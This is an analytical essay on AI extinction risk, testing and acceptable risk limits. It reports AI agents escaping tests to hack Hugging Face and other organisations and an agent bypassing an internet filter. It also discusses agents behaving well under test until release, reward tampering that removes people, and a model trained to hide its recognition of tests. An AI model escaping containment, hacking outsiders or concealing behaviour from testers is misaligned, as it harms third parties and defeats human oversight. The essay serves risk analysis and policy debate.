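In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of it and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, including the attackers, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to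 the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The earliest of these tests was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

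Training can expose outsiders in the same way. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause covered evaluation, so the company treated its own tests as a source of risk.

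These accounts describe break-ins, and a company can correct a badly configured test more easily than a model's goals. Testing can also reduce the total risk even if it adds some. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model would cause extinction if it got free. Releasing it untested carries that full 1% risk. Suppose also that such a model would break out during testing 10% of the time, and that tests would catch it 80% of the time when it didn't. The total risk is then 1% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.28%. Even if tests caught every dangerous model that didn't break out, the 0.1% risk from running them would remain. Testing is therefore safer than releasing the model untested, but the whole 0.28% is extra risk compared with never building it.

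### What no trial can observe

Nobody can run a trial to see whether a system causes extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that even indirect experiments typically require building powerful AI first, which increases the risk if there is one. Tests therefore measure precursors, such as whether a model can hack, copy itself or resist shutdown.

Engineers have estimated the probability of accidents they had never observed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. For AI, one might multiply the probabilities that a system can break out, that it tries, that nobody stops it, and that humanity then dies out. Tests bear mainly on the first two. Suppose testing leads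 to an estimate of 10% for each of those, while informed people's estimates for each of the other two range from 1% to 50%. The result then ranges from one in a million to one in 400, and better tests of the model would do little to narrow that range.

The reactor method also requires a list of the ways things can go wrong. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, share Navaie's view that general-purpose AI lacks well-defined types of failure. One adaptation they describe, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, estimates a band of risk and records the assumptions behind it. This makes disagreements visible but can't settle them.

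A simulated world would be a safer place to look for the danger. Kovarik and colleagues ask what one would have to contain to help evaluate the argument that a sufficiently powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would destroy humanity. It must have outcomes that represent extinction, so a racing game in which the player's boat can crash is not enough. It must let the AI modify or dismantle almost anything. It must also include at least one of the ways around human restrictions that the argument relies on, such as other agents through which the AI can act. For a rigorous result, experts would also have to find a strategy for the AI in that world and prove that it is close to the best possible. Each required feature makes the simulation more complex, which makes such a proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether AI will cause extinction. They suggest that current scientific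 methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates that extinction is very likely or very unlikely.

### Cohen's dilemma

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, apply these difficulties to long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that choose plans by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. Testers could check whether such an agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity, but it may succeed. They could give it a fake opportunity instead, but a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until its release. Testing a sufficiently capable agent is therefore either dangerous or uninformative, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build one.

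In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen explains why he expects such an agent to have an incentive to escape. Training an agent with rewards selects for whatever behaviour brings the most reward. An agent that took over the mechanism delivering the reward could set the reward to its maximum, and would then gain by removing anything that might interrupt it, including people. This conclusion assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, gathers information when the benefit justifies the effort, and does not rule out in advance that tampering would bring more reward. It also assumes that trying to tamper has little downside for the agent and that a takeover is possible. Cohen described the language models of the time as weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their ability to imitating human text, and he considers imitators much safer.

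The dilemma does not cover agents that cannot tell a fake opportunity from a real one. Cohen accepts that tricking them would work for a while, but he warns that hundreds of papers and years of success with such agents would have no relevance to the first one that could see through the trick. He is right if agents can recognise a good imitation by the time they can escape. If they become able to escape first, testers could catch a dangerous agent while they could still fool it.

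So far, tests have been informative. The break-in at Hugging Face was dangerous, but OpenAI learned a great deal about its agents from it. Cohen can accept this, since he applies the dilemma only to systems above some level of ability. But it is hard to know when a system has reached that level, because a dangerous agent that recognised every test would produce the same clean record as a harmless one.

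Cohen does accept that an agent's design can provide assurance. He has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and receives rewards only for the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It would have nothing to gain from influencing the outside world, however capable it was. He concedes that the isolation would be inconvenient for some commercial uses, and a company in a competitive market may not accept that.

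### Whether fixing small failures leads to a larger one

Even if tests find many faults and developers fix them, the outcome might be worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, introduce this possibility with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a height that could kill her, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

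1. A safety failure will occur, for example an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

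One objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Defenders of the argument answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last while damage requires no precision, and that even if safety usually stays ahead, a single lapse could be enough to cause extinction. These are good reasons to expect that safety measures will often fail, but the argument works only if failure is close to certain, and they do not show that.

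The argument looks only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is plainly right if the other attacks will happen anyway. Letting a small disaster happen can be better only if it might prevent a larger one, for instance by frightening people into stopping.

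The choice therefore depends on how likely an early accident is to make people prevent a later failure, and how likely a safety measure is to prevent both. Suppose the accident would kill 10,000 people and the later failure would kill all eight billion. If the accident has a 30% chance of making people prevent the later failure, and the measure has a 40% chance of preventing both, we should adopt the measure. If the measure has only a 20% chance, and otherwise merely postpones failure, the accident is the lesser evil. When failure is certain, the measure's chance is zero, and the accident is preferable even if its chance of preventing the catastrophe is only slightly more than one in a million. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

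Events in 2026 give a little evidence about how much people learn from accidents. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July break-in. In September another agent got past its restrictions. A few months at one company are a small sample, and an accident that killed thousands might have a much larger effect. But if mild accidents lead only to short pauses, letting them happen is a poor substitute for safety measures.

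Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures serve two purposes. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Limits on what an AI system can reach may similarly both prevent a failure and contain it. Their argument counts more strongly against a fix that only removes a symptom from the test results and lets the company move on to a more powerful model.

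### What other safeguards add

A company can learn from real use by releasing a model to a few users first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for harms that grow with the number of users, because a first stage with 1% of the eventual users should produce about 1% of the harm before the company notices the fault. But an escape requires only one copy of the model and one badly guarded computer, so the first stage could carry much of that risk. A model that behaved well only while people were watching could also pass every early stage.

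A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so a developer who writes one has to explain what its tests are supposed to prove. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety policies. They object that, in AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody has found a problem with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the case for it. A safety case that leaves out those decisions can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

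In September 2026, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). This moved the burden of proof to an earlier stage, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, although the confidence required is OpenAI's own. Navaie defends structured evidence by comparing it to clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about a drug easier to challenge. The comparison supports better records, but doctors can withdraw a drug after the first deaths, and nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

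Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might avoid the circularity Häggström worries about, because it does not rely on the model's behavior. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Testers could not have learned this from the actions alone.

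However, methods for detecting whether a model recognizes a test are not yet reliable. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, and to leave that suspicion out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, and none did consistently better than chance. They regard this as an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Some of the failed predictions could, however, be due to the symbol not accurately marking when the model recognized a test. On one set of agent tests, the original model said it suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of cases, while the retrained model printed the symbol in at most 0.4%.

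In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A developer can act on a failed test even if the model recognised that it was being tested. A pass by a retrained version is harder to interpret, because retraining may have removed the tendency to exceed its scope or taught the model to hide it during tests. If the new version can recognise the tests, the results would look the same in both cases.

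## How limits on residual risk are set

A developer who could measure a model's risk exactly would still have to decide whether it was low enough to accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have made such decisions for decades, and a few physicists have had to make them about the risk of ending the world.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Regulators used accident records to set aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, starting from the risk that passengers already faced. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and gave each a hundredth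 of that allowance, or one in a billion hours.

Regulators do not apply this number to software. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing cannot show that a program fails so rarely, so regulators instead require its makers to follow a development process that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows.

British nuclear regulation sets a limit on risk and requires operators to keep reducing risk below it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive put the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. It treats any risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below about 1 in 1 million a year, it usually requires no further reduction. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

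An English court explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new valve would remove a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that kills ten people. Over forty years, it would save 0.4 lives on average. If the regulator values each life at £2 million, close to the British government's figure, the valve is worth £800,000. The operator must buy it if it costs that much, and probably even if it costs several times more.

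Under this rule, a safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. At £2 million per life, it would be worth £16 billion, so a company could not easily call it too expensive.

Safety cases belong to the same tradition. Feakins and colleagues explain that the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own design meets it, which leaves more freedom than fixed rules do. But the operator's assessment has to include an acceptable level of risk. A safety case for an AI model cannot show that the model is safe enough until someone has set that level.

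### From hundreds of deaths to eight billion

Regulators also limit the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The Health and Safety Executive regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. One way to extend this limit to deadlier accidents is to keep the expected number of deaths constant, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The limit for an accident that kills eight billion people would then be about 1 in 800 billion a year.

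Dutch guidelines for industrial sites are stricter about large accidents. They allow a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million for an accident that kills a hundred, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. For an accident that kills 50 people, the Dutch limit is 500 times lower than the British one. Extended to eight billion deaths, the Dutch rule gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, some 80 billion times lower than the British result. There is no accident record to show how steeply the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises to the point of extinction.

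One reason to prefer the steeper rule is that regulators set their limits assuming they can correct mistakes. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the American regulator estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second aircraft crashed within five months, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, but nobody would be left to make such a correction after human extinction.

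One reason to doubt both results is that they are far below the natural risks humanity already faces. If the chance of extinction from an asteroid is one in 100 million a year, lowering the risk from AI from one in a billion to one in 800 billion would hardly improve humanity's chances of survival, and it could cost a great deal. But this objection concerns how much to spend on removing the last small part of the risk, and it does not support a limit of 1% or 2%.

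The limits also apply to a single site. If each of a hundred sites has a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of a major accident, the chance of at least one major accident across all of them is about 2% a year. Anyone setting a limit for AI would have to specify whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

To apply any limit, someone has to add up the risks that count towards it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that this is unusually hard for advanced AI because nobody can list the possible disasters. A doctor worried that a new drug will harm the liver at least knows what liver damage looks like. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a method from terrorism insurance. In 2024, an American government programme had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with details as specific as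 the street corner and the wind speed. For AI, one team would write equally detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain alarm as well as complacency, since an implausible story is easier to recognise when every step is written out.

The method suits disasters that leave survivors who can make claims. Underwriters have a strong reason to estimate the risk of these disasters accurately, because they lose money if they are wrong. But they would lose no money by underestimating the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

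### The atomic test of 1945

The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to set off their neighbours. For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to heat the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. They calculated that the losses would be greater at every temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. Their surviving report is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test, although physicists had worked on the problem since 1942.

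The report contains no probability and no limit. The well-known limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the former director of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

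There are good reasons to doubt this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later rejected the figure and said that ignition had never been possible. The 1946 calculation compares energy gained with energy lost, so it is hard to see how it could yield a figure so close to the limit. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he would not have accepted any appreciable chance of doing so. Buck may have misunderstood him, or Compton may have offered three in a million as an illustration.

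If Compton did set that limit, it was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. He would have weighed those deaths against a war that was killing millions and the fear that Germany would build the bomb first, though Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

Häggström sees a similarity between the 1946 report and the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", but released the model anyway. In both cases, the people in charge recorded their remaining doubt but did not state how much doubt would have stopped them.

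### The particle colliders

In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, critics feared that it might destroy the Earth. The most discussed fear involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Two groups of physicists examined the danger. Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek wrote a review for the laboratory, and Dar, De Rújula and Heinz published a separate study.

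Dar and colleagues and the Busza group both used natural collisions as evidence about the collider's risk. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. If dangerous strangelets could form, collisions in space should also have produced them, and they would have fallen into stars and made them explode. The number of exploding stars that astronomers see therefore limits how often this can happen. From such evidence, Dar and colleagues derived a bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability that the collider would cause a catastrophe. The Busza group's most cautious bound was about 1 in 100,000, but the group also had theoretical reasons, which it considered sufficient, to think that dangerous strangelets could not form at all.

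Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that such bounds were not reassuring on their own. With six billion people alive, Dar and colleagues' bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the Busza group's allowed up to 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an ordinary experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent compared the bounds with the rules for protecting the public from radiation and concluded that, to be consistent with those rules, the risk should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about six expected deaths in a million years, even if future generations are given no value.

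Kent objected that people had worked out what the evidence could show and then declared it good enough, when they should have first asked how strong it needed to be. His argument does not show that the collider was dangerous, since the bounds were only upper limits on the probability of disaster, which may well have been zero. A defender can reply that people accept many activities on theoretical grounds without demanding an observed bound of 10⁻¹⁵. How far they can rely on the theory depends on the chance that it contains a mistake, which Ord and colleagues' formula takes into account.

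CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned another review before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. CERN states in its public summary that natural collisions on Earth have already matched about a million runs of the collider's whole experimental programme. By the rule of 3/n, a million runs without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about three in a million on the risk per run, the same figure as in Buck's story. But the Earth's survival is weak evidence by itself, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by considering when the Earth formed compared with other planets. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind destroy a planet like ours less than once in a billion years.

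The natural collisions used as evidence also had to resemble those in the collider. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones and have survived. No machine more intelligent than people has ever occurred in nature, so the strongest evidence for the safety of the colliders has no counterpart in AI.

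### Limits proposed for AI

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%. Aaronson argued that many other things threaten humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them justifies the risk. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. His argument depends on AI lowering the other risks by more than two percentage points, and on slower AI development not bringing the same benefits.

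Häggström puts his limit far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he thinks is well into double-digit percentages, without giving an exact number. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of GPT-5 causing human extinction would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not think the calculation alone proves that taking such a risk is wrong, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

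Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors have proposed a much lower limit of under 0.001% per century. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the extinction risk from AI with that from a giant asteroid. Impacts as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happen perhaps once in 100 million years. If such an impact would end humanity, the natural risk is about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century.

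Nuclear safety provides a stricter precedent for using nature as a standard. In 1986 America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. A limit equal to the asteroid risk would let AI add as much risk as asteroids already pose, whereas 0.1% of the asteroid risk would be one in 100 billion a year.

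| Limit | Applies to | Expected deaths at the limit, with eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2% | Continued AI development | 160 million |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, 0.001% | A century | 80,000 |
| Compton, according to Buck, three in a million | One bomb test | 24,000 |
| Russell's asteroid comparison, one in 100 million a year | A century | 8,000 |
| British limit for major accidents, scaled up | A century | 1 |
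| Kent, 10⁻¹⁵ a year | A century | 0.0008 |

The strictest of these limits is about 200 billion times lower than Aaronson's, even if his 2% covers a whole century. Most of the spread comes from the choice of comparison. Aaronson compares the risk with everything AI might achieve, Russell with the existing risk from natural causes, and Kent with the risk a company may legally impose on its neighbours. All of the limits except Aaronson's would rule out a risk of 0.1%, so people who disagree about the right comparison can still agree that present AI is too risky if they think it is that dangerous.

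Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that a fixed probability is the right way to think about AI. He rejects the picture of building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. This is also true of nuclear reactors, and regulators still set a ceiling on their risk, which determines how safe builders must make them.

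### How the risk accumulates

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter separately to every release. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries its own 2% risk, the probability that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 50% after 35 releases. At one such release a month, that would take just under three years.

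Aaronson's own limit does not permit this, because it applies to AI development as a whole. The calculation is an objection to a company or regulator judging each model by itself.

It also assumes that we learn nothing about the next release from surviving one. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that all such models are deadly and a 98% chance that none are. If we survived the first release, we would know that none are deadly, so the total risk would stay at 2% no matter how many releases followed. The truth may be somewhere in between, because a company learns something from each release, but the next model is usually more capable.

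As models grow more capable, a risk limit for each release can be misleading even when everyone obeys it. Suppose the first model carries a 0.1% extinction risk and each later one is 20% riskier than the last. A 2% limit would allow 17 releases and block the 18th, but the 17 together would carry a risk of about 10%, five times the limit. A limit meant to protect humanity therefore has to cover all releases together, including those of competitors.

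### What current rules require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments on managing severe risks, and companies have since published frameworks that describe how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The main company frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The European Union also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which companies that sign it can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. None of these rules sets a maximum probability of extinction or any other catastrophe.

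| Rules | What calls for stronger safeguards | Standard for the remaining risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Risk tiers that the company defines, mainly by capability | The company's own acceptance criteria | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| Anthropic | Capability and usage thresholds | A judgement that the benefits justify the risks; a "strong argument" for safety is its recommendation for the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
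| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" | A safety case that the risk is acceptable | A governance body within the company |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a number. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. Estimates of probability are optional. Loss of human control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They may not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable by their own criteria. The code also requires "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these and that experts have not agreed on what they are. So a company must write down its criteria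 and follow them, and the AI Office can challenge it, but two companies could choose very different levels of risk. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. It is based on the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows how a capability level works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. In September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and within days began to release the model with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted. Reaching the highest level required stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release,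 and OpenAI judged whether the safeguards were strong enough.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the first but criticises it for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Without that, the post argues, the framework is not much of a commitment. OpenAI may still add this standard, since Axios reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework.

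Anthropic also states its standards in words rather than numbers. For models that could secretly undermine human control, its policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the models will not cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic does not specify how large an increase would be substantial. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take that to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, for a total risk of 0.4%. Another might think of 0.01% and 20%, for a total of 0.002%. The first total is 200 times the second, and only the first would exceed a limit of 0.1%.

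One reasonable defence of verbal standards is that a company that had to state a probability might produce a precise figure from guesses, and the figure could hide weak evidence that a written argument would expose. Aviation regulators made a similar choice about software. But those regulators decide which development process is strict enough, and an aircraft maker cannot approve its own software merely because it finds its argument strong.

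### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards it would require, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not meet them. The policy gave no number for "acceptable", but the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

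The third version, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, changed that by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

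Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although competitive pressure to take risks would be strong in such a race. Anthropic clarified in the April entry of its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause in that case, and its current policy adds that it would strongly consider doing so.

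The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees this as replacing firm commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself, but he prefers an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have broken quietly. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force. Suppose a careful company's models carry a 1% risk and a careless rival's carry 3%. If the careful company stops and its customers move to the rival, the total risk could rise. But every company can make this argument about the others, and if all of them do, none will stop, even if the total risk is far above any limit in the table of proposals. British regulators do not let a plant exceed the ceiling, even if a worse plant would otherwise take its customers.

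If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risk with the risk from competitors, the policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to approve the report as well. Anthropic must then also disclose if it considers the absolute risk significant. It must obtain an outside review if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information. The reviewers can comment but cannot block a decision.

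A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. This doubling is a measure of speed, not of the chance of harm. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI had contributed.

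*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors days later that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold. If Anthropic expects a highly capable model soon, whether it must delay now depends mainly on its rivals. It would have to delay only if it concluded that no rival was close behind, or that every rival with a comparable model could show that it was safe.

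## Utilitarian answers: weighing extinction against benefits

Aaronson, Russell and Kent proposed different limits because each compared the risk of extinction with a different thing. Utilitarians use a single standard, choosing whichever option has the highest expected wellbeing, but calculations of this kind have supported accepting extinction risks as low as almost zero and as high as 97%. The calculations rest on different assumptions about whose wellbeing counts, how much longer lives and greater wealth would add to it, and what would exist in humanity's place.

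### Present people and future people

The simplest calculation counts only people alive today. Häggström used it to get 8,000 expected deaths from a one in a million risk of extinction. By this count, extinction is only slightly worse than a disaster that spares a few people.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit rejected this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. They would be right if only present deaths counted, because with today's population the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, on a planet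 that may stay habitable for another billion years. If they died too, none of the people who might have lived in that time would exist.

Total utilitarianism supports Parfit because it counts future beings equally with present ones. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. This excludes people who would never be born because of extinction, so on this view the second war is worse mainly because it kills 80 million more people.

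In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent, which a total utilitarian counts as a loss. He supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives if each person lives for a century. A one in a million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than a million times the 8,000 expected deaths among present people. His larger estimates, which include minds running on computers around other stars, reach 10⁵² lives, but philosophers dispute whether anyone should multiply tiny probabilities by such large numbers.

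Bostrom summed up the practical advice as "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not offer it as an absolute principle. It is less strict than the Extinction Principle because it permits an act that risks extinction if the act lowers the total risk. It also protects intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not that life is human.

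A total utilitarian who follows this rule has little reason to hurry. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a delay in settling galaxies wastes only a small fraction of what they could support, because they will last for billions of years. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

### What delay costs people alive today

People alive today would not live through a ten-million-year delay, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when building superintelligence would be best for them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, between 0.7% and 0.8% of the world's population.

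If AI ended these deaths, everyone who died during a year's delay would lose the same long future that each person would lose through extinction. A year's delay would therefore be about as bad for people alive now as an extra 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk would be worth taking to end these deaths 68 minutes sooner, since 8,000 people die in that time. To justify a 0.2% risk, AI would have to end these deaths about three months sooner, and to justify a 10% risk, about 13 years sooner.

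This is a serious argument for accepting some risk, but only if the system would bring that date forward, and a slightly better chatbot might not.

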